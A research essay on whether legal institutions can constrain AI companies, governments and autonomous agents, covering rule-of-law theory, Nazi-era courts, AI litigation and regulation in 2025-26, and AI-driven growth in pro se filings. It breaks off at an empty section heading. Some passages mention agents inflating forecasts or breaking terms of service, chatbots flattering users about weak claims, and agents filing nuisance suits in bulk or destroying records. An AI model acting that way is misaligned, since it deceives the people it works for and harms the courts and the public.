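# Whether the rule of law and legal institutions can survive transformative AI

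## What does the rule of law mean, and what does it need in order to work?

The rule of law means that people who hold power, including the government, exercise it under public, general and stable rules that independent courts apply. It depends on legal institutions: the legislatures, courts, regulators, tax authorities and police that make, apply and enforce law. Many plans for governing artificial intelligence (AI) assume these institutions will work. A plan to license AI developers, make them pay for the harm they cause or tax their profits works only if a regulator can refuse the licence, a court can award damages and someone can collect the money. It is an open question whether institutions would still do any of this once AI systems are far more capable than people.

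Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever kind of system it is. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts in the world with little supervision. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) gives the example of a company founder who hands market research, a product prototype and a pitch to investors to three agents and then lets them work on their own. If the first agent breaks a website's terms of service while gathering data, or the third inflates its forecasts, it has done something that could be a legal wrong if a person did it. But the agent is not a legal person, so a victim cannot simply sue it, and Kolt thinks it is difficult to hold the founder liable for what an autonomous system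 did.

### Thin and thick definitions

Philosophers since Aristotle have asked whether it is better to be ruled by the best laws or the best man, and they still dispute what the rule of law includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, revised June 2026) describes a core that most of them accept. People in authority should act within established public norms rather than on their own preferences, and citizens should comply even with laws they dislike. Nobody should be above the law, and everybody should have access to its protection.

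The best-known attempt to make this precise comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who set out eight principles in *The Morality of Law* (1964). In plain words:

1. Laws are general. They cover kinds of people and kinds of conduct, and do not single out the ruler's enemies by name.
2. Laws are public, so that people can find out what they are.
3. Laws look forward. They apply to what people will do, and not to what they have already done.
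4. Laws are clear enough for people, or at least their lawyers, to understand.
5. Laws are consistent, so that nobody has to break one in order to obey another.
6. Laws ask only for what people can actually do.
7. Laws are stable enough for people to plan around them.
8. Officials act in line with the laws that the state has published.

Careful drafting can satisfy the first seven of Fuller's principles on paper, and an AI system might draft as carefully as a parliament. The eighth, which Fuller called congruence, is about conduct. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes it as conformity between law on the books and law in the world. A legislature cannot achieve that by passing another statute.

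Fuller thought the eight principles had moral weight because a government that follows them treats its subjects as responsible agents who can follow rules, and accepts limits on itself in return for their obedience. He also suspected that even very bad regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into law. His critics pointed to the slave law of the American South and to apartheid in South Africa, where legislators wrote cruelty into law with little hesitation.

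Joseph Raz, the most influential of those who took the other side, started from the idea that law should be able to guide conduct, so that people can plan their lives. According to Paul Craig's *Formal and Substantive Conceptions of the Rule of Law*, Raz derived from this a list that overlaps with Fuller's (open, clear, stable, forward-looking rules) and adds an independent judiciary, access to the courts, and limits on the discretion of enforcement agencies. Raz saw these as virtues in the way that sharpness is a virtue in a knife, which helps it cut well whatever its owner wants to cut. He accepted the implications of this view. The most provocative, which Michael McIlwaine disputes in *Denying Human Rights, Upholding the Rule of Law*, is that an undemocratic system built on racial segregation and religious persecution could, in principle, conform to the rule of law better than the Western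 democracies do. Double Aspect's blog post *Lost Virtue* (2018) quotes Raz's later, softer view that the rule of law tends to secure a government that manifestly intends to serve the interests of the governed.

Thicker definitions include rights in the rule of law. The English judge Tom Bingham argued that a state which savagely persecutes part of its people does not observe the rule of law, even if its officials scrupulously follow duly enacted statutes. Other writers add private property, human dignity or the right to vote. Raz replied that if the rule of law means the rule of good law, then nobody can explain it without a complete social philosophy, and the phrase has no useful function of its own. Jeremy Waldron proposes a more modest addition, a list of procedures to accompany Fuller's list of formal requirements, because the prisoners at Guantanamo Bay lacked, and their lawyers demanded,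 a hearing at which they could answer the evidence.

The thin definition, combined with Waldron's requirement of hearings, is more useful for asking whether the rule of law can survive. It separates whether courts would still bind the powerful from whether the law they applied would be good. It is also easier to satisfy, so institutions that fail it also fail every thicker version.

### Courts that sit, courts that people obey, courts that constrain

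Even on the thin definition, people who ask whether the rule of law has survived somewhere may be asking whether courts and statutes still exist, whether people obey court orders, or whether those orders constrain the powerful, including the government that pays the judges.

A court can issue judgments that everyone ignores. People can also obey the courts in a state that the law does not constrain. This is more common than it sounds, and legal theorists call it "rule by law". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a state that uses law to control its citizens and tries never to let anyone use law to control the state. Such a state can have punctual courts, enforceable contracts and well-drafted statutes. It can even have formal equality before the law, since, as Craig notes, quoting the constitutional scholar Geoffrey Marshall, the same law that binds everybody may provide that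 nobody can sue the Crown.

Nazi Germany is the classic case of courts that kept sitting while the rule of law failed. *The Dual State* (2017), first published in 1941, is a study of that system by Ernst Fraenkel, a labour lawyer who worked in the Berlin courts until 1938. In what he called the "normative state", courts and agencies applied statutes and precedents, and they continued to protect contracts, private property and the freedom of businesses to trade. In the "prerogative state", the political police and the party acted without legal limits. The legal basis for the prerogative state was an emergency decree of 28 February 1933, issued the day after the fire at the Reichstag, the parliament building in Berlin. Its stated purpose was defence against Communist violence, but the courts soon let the police use it against Jehovah's Witnesses, a Catholic youth group that had gone hiking,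 and a Protestant nursing association that competed with the local Red Cross.

The Prussian Supreme Administrative Court gave up its powers of review in stages. In October 1934 it still claimed an unqualified right to review what the political police did. By May 1935 it had exempted the Gestapo, the secret police, but still reviewed the ordinary police. In March 1936 it dismissed the appeal of a missionary whom a magistrate had ordered out of a district, although it had recently struck down a similar expulsion because the statute on freedom of movement did not permit it. A law of February 1936 had put the Gestapo's "orders and affairs" beyond review, and a printer's error had changed the "and" to "in", which allowed the court to treat an ordinary magistrate's order as an order in the Gestapo's affairs.

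After that, German courts could not review political police actions, and the police decided which actions were political. A German could go to court over the seizure of six dream books and two sets of fortune-teller's cards, but not over the seizure of a papal encyclical. When a Jewish lawyer who had emigrated asked for a birth certificate, the Gestapo told the registrar not to issue it, although the statute required the registrar to do so. The Reichsgericht, the highest ordinary court, held that judges could not examine the Gestapo's reasons.

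In the town of Eutin, the new authorities jailed the mayor they had removed from office. Eleven days later he signed a document giving up his salary and agreeing to pay 3,000 marks for harm to the town's reputation, a kind of damages that German law did not recognise. In the same document he declared that nobody had put him under duress. When he later tried to withdraw the waiver, the interior minister claimed authority over the case, and no court heard it.

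Winning in court did not help much either. Douglas Morris, a legal historian writing in JUSTICE, describes the Delatowsky case, in which dismissed employees relied on contract rights from before 1933. The judges could rule for the Gestapo at once and keep some of their standing, or rule against it and lose that standing when the Gestapo ignored the ruling. *Fraenkel's Dual State*, a later history of labour law under the regime, describes the same drift over a longer period, in which the boundary between the two states kept shifting and the authorities eventually steered the courts.

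Fraenkel worked mainly from judgments printed in German law journals. Censors held back judgments of the political criminal courts, so the published record probably understates how bad things were. It is still enough to establish that anyone who had counted sitting judges or enforced contracts in Berlin in 1937 would have found a working legal system. Fraenkel thought the regime kept this system because nobody could run a country of 80 million people with a capitalist economy unless most dealings followed definite rules.

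### From a statute to ten million dollars

The German courts failed most plainly at congruence, Fuller's eighth principle, which takes a great deal of work even in a well-run country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that laws set out both what citizens must do and what officials must do when citizens don't comply. Enforcement is the second part, the steps that put a rule or judgment into effect, such as making someone pay money or stop doing something.

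Suppose a law requires a company to pay for the damage if it stores chemicals carelessly. A depot catches fire and destroys the factory next door, causing a loss of 10 million dollars.

The rule exists because civil servants drafted it, legislators voted for it and a government printer published it. Nobody in government has to notice that the depot has broken it. The factory's owner sees the ruins, and a fire investigator or an insurer's engineer traces the fire to the depot. The owner's lawyer then has to search the company register and the land register for whoever ran the site, and send a process server to hand the claim to a named person at a physical address.

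Proving the facts takes longest. Lawyers exchange documents, witnesses testify to what they can remember, and experts disagree about the temperature at which a solvent ignites. A judge, or in the United States often a jury, decides which account is more likely to be true. The judge then enters judgment for $10 million, which an appeal court may review.

At this point the owner has only a written judgment. If the depot company does not pay, the owner goes back to the court for an order of seizure, which a clerk issues. A sheriff, marshal or bailiff, depending on the country, takes the order to the company's bank, where an employee freezes the account and transfers what is in it. If that falls short, the officer can have the land and the trucks sold at auction, and if someone bars the gate, the police come. A company with only 2 million dollars in assets will pay at most 2 million, however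 large the judgment. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof".

A legal claim can lose most of its value even when each step in enforcing it usually works, because the owner collects only if every step succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps after enactment succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and that the company can pay in full. The owner then collects in 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of cases, so a claim for 10 million dollars is worth about 5.9 million on average. If each step succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the owner collects in about 17 per cent of cases, and the claim is worth about 1.7 million.

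Most defendants settle, or their insurer pays, before a sheriff has to seize anything, because everyone involved expects the judgment to be enforced if necessary. Enforcement is therefore more important than the small number of seizures would suggest, and it could weaken for some time before anybody outside the courts noticed.

### What the chain takes for granted

The people in this story can do their jobs because of some facts about the world that no legislature enacted.

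1. Disputes arrive at human speed. People need weeks or years to fall out, find a lawyer and file a claim, so a limited number of judges can more or less keep up.
2. Courts can identify defendants, and defendants own things. Behind the harm stands a person or a company with a name, an address and something that an officer can seize.
3. Officials carry out orders, and they can refuse to. A judgment takes effect only through clerks, sheriffs, police officers and bank staff. An unlawful command from a ruler needs people like them as well, and they may balk at it, though the registrar who withheld the birth certificate did not.
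4. States need their citizens. Governments get their taxes, their soldiers and most of their work from the population, which gives them a reason to keep its cooperation.
5. No party is far stronger than all the others put together. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the picture of a "narrow corridor", in which state and society are each strong enough to hold the other in check, and they warn that nothing guarantees it will last. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related point about individuals, counting their approximate equality in strength among the basic facts that give law its point.

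## How well does law bind AI companies and governments today?

In 2025 and 2026, the conditions that legal enforcement depends on still more or less held. AI companies had names, addresses and bank accounts, and human officials carried out court orders. The companies mostly did what courts and regulators told them to, including paying large sums and disclosing awkward facts in public filings. The record of governments is harder to judge. Smugglers broke one of the most important rules about AI on a large scale.

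### A copyright case that ended in payment

In 2024, Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for copying their books without permission. Copyright owners can enforce their own rights, so the authors did not need the government to act first. In 2025, Judge William Alsup found that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and a second judge approved the deal on 20 July 2026.

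Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement has begun to pay out. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website scheduled the first instalment, about 70 per cent of each award, for the week of 23 November. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, put it at $2,203.56 for each of nearly 450,000 works, or just under a billion dollars in total. Bloomsbury's first receipt was £7.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement*. Anthropic went public that month, which made the rest of the settlement due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

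Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was about four times the minimum a court could have awarded for wilful infringement and 2 per cent of the maximum. US law allows between $750 and $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, which comes to between about $360 million and $72 billion for the roughly 482,000 books in the case. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) defends the figure, arguing that courts rarely award the maximum and that appeals could have delayed payment for years. Anthropic could afford the settlement, which was about 1 per cent of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports it had on hand by the time it filed to go public. Charles Graeber, one of the three lead plaintiffs, told NPR in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) that he was proud of the result but hesitant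 to call it an all-out win.

The settlement also left out most of what Anthropic took. The company downloaded about 7 million copies. Many were duplicates, and others were foreign editions or books whose copyright had not been registered in time, so their owners could not claim. The agreement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated copies. That duty is much harder to check than the payments, which hundreds of thousands of people can confirm they received, because almost nobody outside the company can see what is on its servers.

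### OpenAI and its charitable purpose

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later built a very large business. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over that change and sought $150 billion. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI defended itself in court and won, so it had no order to obey. The sum at stake was a hundred times the Bartz settlement, and a loss on that scale would have been a much harder test of whether the company obeys the courts.

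The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions on OpenAI's restructuring without a trial. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and both officials supervise charities and can go to court to stop one from giving away its assets. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, partly because investors preferred ordinary shares. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan, on conditions. OpenAI's nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model.

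An attorney general could enforce some of these duties more easily than others. Corporate documents show who appoints the directors, but the official would have to reconstruct a director's reasons for voting to release a model from minutes, emails and testimony. Still, unlike the copyright case, the conditions apply to the company's safety decisions. The officials obtained them because OpenAI needed their consent at the time.

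### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department is a better test of whether law binds a government. The company signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

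Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on the appeal court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

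The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts. In August a judge in San Francisco held one designation unlawful. She found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). But on 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, under a 2018 procurement security law, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work that the Pentagon thought the contract allowed. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

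The American judges examined the Pentagon's reasons, which German judges in the 1930s declined to do with the Gestapo's. One of the American judges dissented, and a judge in San Francisco ruled against the government. Such review is a real constraint on power, but it barely changed the practical result here. The San Francisco ruling covered only one of two designations, and the Pentagon could still use the other to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work. A government with two statutes that serve the same end can lose on one and still get what it wanted. The government also benefited from the timing, because the 180 days for removing Claude ran out on 2 September, three weeks before the appeal court ruled. The dispute is good evidence that US officials still defend their actions in court, but much weaker evidence that they would obey an order to give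 up something they badly wanted, because the rulings never required them to.

### New safety statutes, and the attempt to override them

The authors relied on copyright law and the attorneys general on charity law, both much older than AI. Legislatures have also written rules for the developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
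|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most powerful models, assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
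| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |

SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own published framework, which turns a company's promise about safety into a legal duty. But the penalty is weak, because a $1 million fine is less than a thousandth of one per cent of what a company with $131 billion on hand holds. A developer racing a competitor could treat the fine as a minor expense. EU fines are set as a percentage of turnover, so they grow with the company and are in principle the more serious threat.

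EU lawmakers have been less firm about the AI Act's timetable. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks decide on loans, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. During the delay, the people the rules were meant to protect would be no better off than if companies had disobeyed them.

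In the United States, the federal government is challenging state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. President Donald Trump then pursued the same goal by executive order. In December 2025 he told the justice department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told other officials to look for ways to withhold federal money from states that kept such laws. An executive order cannot override a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. But the threat still matters, because a developer that expects a duty to disappear has less reason to hire the staff and build the systems to comply with it. Fuller included stability among his eight principles for much the same reason.

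### What securities law brought out

The most informative official disclosure about AI progress in 2026 was Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October under the US Securities Act of 1933, which does not address AI safety. The Act requires a company that wants to sell shares to the public to register them first and to describe its business and its risks. According to the cover of Anthropic's filing, nobody may sell the shares until the registration takes effect. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omission, investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares.

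Anthropic's voluntary safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the pace of progress to double, which the policy defines as achieving in one year what would take two at the baseline rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

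Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. This suggests that Anthropic made the statement when it did because of its duty to investors, though it had also promised to publish more on the subject soon. The timing also suggests that the law worked because Anthropic wanted more than $80 billion from the public and could not raise it without the filing.

The Securities Act required Anthropic only to tell investors about the threshold, not to slow down after reaching it or let outsiders check the forecast. The filing does not name the future models behind the forecast, and it gives neither a date nor a size for the speed-up that Anthropic expects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read an unredacted version of an earlier risk report and calculated from its figures a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of the doubling. Anthropic had redacted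 some of the evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. The company's next steps depend mostly on its own policy, which commits it to monitor its research more closely and produce reports that outsiders review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic has declined to commit to those unilaterally.

### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The commerce department administers the rule, and federal prosecutors bring criminal cases against violators. Smugglers still took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, according to a 2025 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its middle estimate was 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records, but evasion was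 routine even at the low end.

Prosecutors catch some chip smugglers. In December 2025 the justice department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, some labelled with a made-up company's name. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, that is about 6,400 chips, or less than 5 per cent of the middle estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. On the day of the announcement, Trump said he would relax the export rule by letting Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

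Export controls on chips are much harder to enforce than copyright was in Bartz, although they are just as binding in law and their penalties include prison. The authors in Bartz could name the company that had copied their books, and the company had money within reach of an American court. When chips are smuggled, the government lacks a defendant it can find and property it can seize. A chip can pass through several shell companies and a third country before it reaches a data centre in China, and by then the exporter may have dissolved. The final user may own nothing in the United States and may never need an American bank or a licence.

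### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord initially set no deadlines. On 3 December, the signatories agreed with the administration's AI task force that by 31 December each company would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

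A company that misses a deadline under the accord faces no penalty, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). An author whom Anthropic failed to pay could go back to the judge, and an investor whom it misled could sue, but nobody can take a signatory to court for failing to hire an auditor. Each company also chooses its own auditor, so the signatories could meet every deadline and still hire lenient ones. The White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

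The companies may well comply anyway, because the federal government is a large customer, decides which chips can be exported, and showed in March what it was willing to do to a supplier that refused its terms. Such pressure works without a published rule, a hearing or a judge. If all six companies have auditors by New Year's Day, that will be much stronger evidence that the administration has influence than that law binds anyone.

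### Why this is weak evidence about more capable AI

Law bound these companies most tightly when they needed something that a legal institution controlled. OpenAI needed two attorneys general to approve its new structure. Anthropic needed a registration statement before it could sell shares, and it would have had a hard time selling them while openly defying a federal court. By Mowshowitz's count, it had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and suppliers who sign contracts of that size expect courts to enforce them. The rule was much less binding on the chip smugglers' customers, who needed far less from the United States.

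AI companies in 2026 depend on human institutions in other ways too. They employ thousands of people who can resign, testify or refuse an order. Their money is in banks that obey court orders, their customers can leave, and their data centres stand on land that the police protect. This dependence could weaken if AI systems did most of a company's work, and a company or government with far more capable AI might be free of most of it. The cases of 2025 and 2026 don't show what such an organisation would do if a court ruled against it.

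The wrongs were also familiar. People at Anthropic downloaded the pirated books in 2021 and 2022, and lawyers later established the number of copies and the sites they came from. Authors received their first payments more than four years after the downloads. That delay was tolerable because the books and the company still existed. The filing that disclosed Anthropic's threshold also warns that, as Claude takes over more of its research, the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes". A court investigating such a company might find no employee who could explain what had happened.

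## Can courts keep up with the number and speed of disputes?

US federal courts now receive nearly twice as many lawsuits involving people without lawyers as they did before ChatGPT's release. For two decades, these self-represented, or "pro se", litigants were a small and steady part of the courts' work, because few laypeople could write a complaint that a federal judge would not dismiss on first reading. A chatbot can now draft one in minutes. The courts have absorbed the increase so far, but they cannot easily add judges, and AI agents could eventually file far more cases than people do.

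### More people suing without lawyers

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005 and 46 million docket entries, the lines in a court's log that record each motion, response, order or hearing. It excludes prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation, such as suits over product recalls.

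Between fiscal 2005 and 2022, about 11 per cent of cases had a self-represented litigant. The share was still 11.4 per cent in 2023, then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The yearly number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 to 41,490, and eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a further 29,323 for 2026 by May. Almost all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs. Self-represented cases made up 59 per cent of the increase in civil filings.

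Shah and Levy also ranked 86 types of case by how often people had represented themselves before AI, and split the list in half. The self-represented share rose sharply in the half that includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely moved in the half that includes patents, product liability and insurance. One would expect this if AI had made drafting easier, because one well-written document may decide a foreclosure case, while a patent case needs expert witnesses and months of argument.

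By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of the increase came from the larger number of cases, but the average case also had more entries, up from 16.9 to 23.3. Cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 entries to 22.5 on average, presumably because lawyers use AI too. These figures cover the 54 of 94 federal districts that publish full data.

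Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so false positives are rare. The flagged share was 1 per cent in 2023, 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and self-represented litigants, but too few by the self-represented, because lawyers and journalists supply much of the archive it came from. If self-represented litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher.

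None of this proves that AI caused the rise. Everybody got ChatGPT at the same time, so there are no courts without it to compare against, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have measured a causal effect. Other factors certainly mattered in some places. In Vermont, self-represented filings went from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. Nearly all the new cases came from people asking a judge to make the immigration agency decide long-delayed applications. Online guides told them to draft the papers with Microsoft's Copilot, but also to file in Vermont because its court was known for being fast. Shah and Levy's results hold without Vermont, though, and in all but six states the 2025 figure was above the highest year before AI. Any other explanation would have to account for a rise that happened almost everywhere, mainly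 in simple cases, and mostly after 2023. AI is by far the most likely cause, although nobody knows how much of the rise it accounts for.

### What happens to the extra cases

Shah and Levy found little sign that judges were dismissing a larger share of cases, as we would expect if AI mostly helped people bring hopeless claims. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 per cent before AI and 63 per cent after. The share that settled rose from roughly 20 to 23 per cent, and outright wins stayed below 1 per cent. Because there were so many more cases, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of those settlements probably went to people who would never have sued without a chatbot.

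*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML, is less encouraging. Among civil rights cases and a mixed category of claims under other statutes, Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints whose style resembled AI writing, with even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. The flagged complaints cited more law than the others, but judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, against 53.6 per cent of the rest, and more of them ended before the defendant answered. The rate at which plaintiffs won did not clearly differ.

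These findings are compatible because Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before and after AI, while Cohen-Sasson compares flagged and unflagged complaints from the same years. Flagged complaints were about 18 per cent of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison (406 of 2,317). A dismissal rate 7.5 points higher in that group raises the overall rate by only about 1.3 points, which would be very hard to see in Shah and Levy's totals. The gap doesn't show that AI made anyone's complaint worse. People with weak claims may be more likely to use a chatbot, and Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots, which tend to agree with their users, may convince people that a weak claim is strong.

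The two studies' headline shares measure different things, although they are almost identical. Shah and Levy's 16.8 per cent is for one year and includes self-represented defendants. Cohen-Sasson's 16.94 per cent covers only plaintiffs and is an average over nearly three years, during which the share was rising, reaching 22.3 per cent in the last quarter. The average is probably this high because Cohen-Sasson counts only original filings, a smaller pool of cases.

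Even a hopeless case takes up a court's time. The Decoder, citing a New York Times report, describes a Minnesota man named Donald Sauve who sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge after his divorce. A judge dismissed his first, handwritten complaint within a month. Sauve returned with a typed complaint, written with ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 additional filings. Court staff had to read and log each one before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz called the trend toward such filings "an existential threat to the federal courts".

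State courts are probably more exposed than federal courts. They hear more than 90 per cent of American civil cases, their filing fees are typically about half the federal fee of $405, and their rules for complaints are looser. About three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases they receive each year already involve someone without a lawyer, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026) describes judges and clerks in these underfunded courts spending more and more time correcting orders and explaining basic procedure. Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect there than in federal court, but they have not yet measured it.

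### How a backlog grows

Federal district courts receive about 300,000 new civil lawsuits a year, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. If they close 300,000 a year and filings rise by a fifth, to 360,000, the backlog will grow by 60,000 cases a year. After five years it will have grown by 300,000, a full year's work, so if cases are handled in order, a new one will wait about a year longer.

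In general, if filings exceed closures by some fraction, the wait grows by that fraction of a year every year. Waits also grow when each case takes more work, because judges close fewer cases. If each case takes 20 per cent more work, the same judges close only 250,000 cases instead of 300,000.

| Filings a year | Closures a year | Added to the backlog each year | Extra wait after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
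| 360,000 | 300,000 | 60,000 | 1 year |
| 360,000 | 250,000 | 110,000 | 2.2 years |
| 600,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 5 years |
| 3,000,000 | 300,000 | 2,700,000 | 45 years |

So far nothing like this has happened. By Shah and Levy's count, civil filings in fiscal 2025 were 14.4 per cent above the average before AI, yet self-represented cases took no longer to finish than in 2015 to 2019. Courts may have had spare capacity, or judges and clerks may be working harder. They may also be giving each case less attention, which would not show up in how long cases take. Whatever the reason, we can infer little from a 14 per cent increase about how courts would handle a further 100 per cent.

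In practice a queue would not reach 45 years, because people would stop joining it. The trouble is that those least able to wait would drop out first. A worker owed three months' wages cannot wait five years and will take a poor settlement or give up. An agent that has filed the same complaint against 10,000 companies loses very little by waiting.

### When agents file, and when harm takes minutes

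In Shah and Levy's simple model, a person sues if the expected gain from filing alone is worth the effort, or if the expected gain with a lawyer exceeds the lawyer's fees. AI reduces the effort. If an agent reduces it almost to zero, the main cost left is the $405 filing fee. A 1 per cent chance of winning $50,000 is worth $500, so even a claim that weak would be worth filing. Filing may pay even with no chance of winning, since a defendant who would spend $10,000 on a defence may pay $2,000 to settle.

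If the defendant also uses AI, each side produces more documents, and the judge has to read them all. Shah and Levy call this an arms race and think the rise in docket entries on both sides may be its beginning. They also worry about government agencies, which cannot quickly expand their legal departments when plaintiffs' costs fall. A company could exploit this to slow down a regulator.

AI could reduce the number of lawsuits. People often go to court because each side overestimates its chances. If both had an accurate and cheap forecast of the result, most could settle at once on roughly what a judge would have ordered. This depends on the forecasts being unbiased, because the flattery that Cohen-Sasson describes would make users overestimate their chances and lead to more lawsuits. Accurate forecasts also wouldn't deter plaintiffs who know that their claim is worthless and file it for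 its nuisance value.

Speed is a separate problem, and extra judges would not solve it. An injunction is a court order to do something or, more often, to stop doing something. In an emergency, an American judge can grant a temporary injunction within a day or so, sometimes without hearing the other side. An AI agent that takes one action a second takes about 260,000 actions in three days.

Automated trading gives some idea of how quickly software can cause harm. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The following year, the securities regulator fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that required brokers to have controls in place before they sent orders to the market. The rule was meant to prevent such losses, and the regulator could punish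 the firm afterwards, but no court could have stopped the loss while it was happening. Punishment and compensation may be enough for harms that money can repair, but they cannot undo the harm when an AI agent destroys records or releases private data.

### Fees, sanctions and private arbitration

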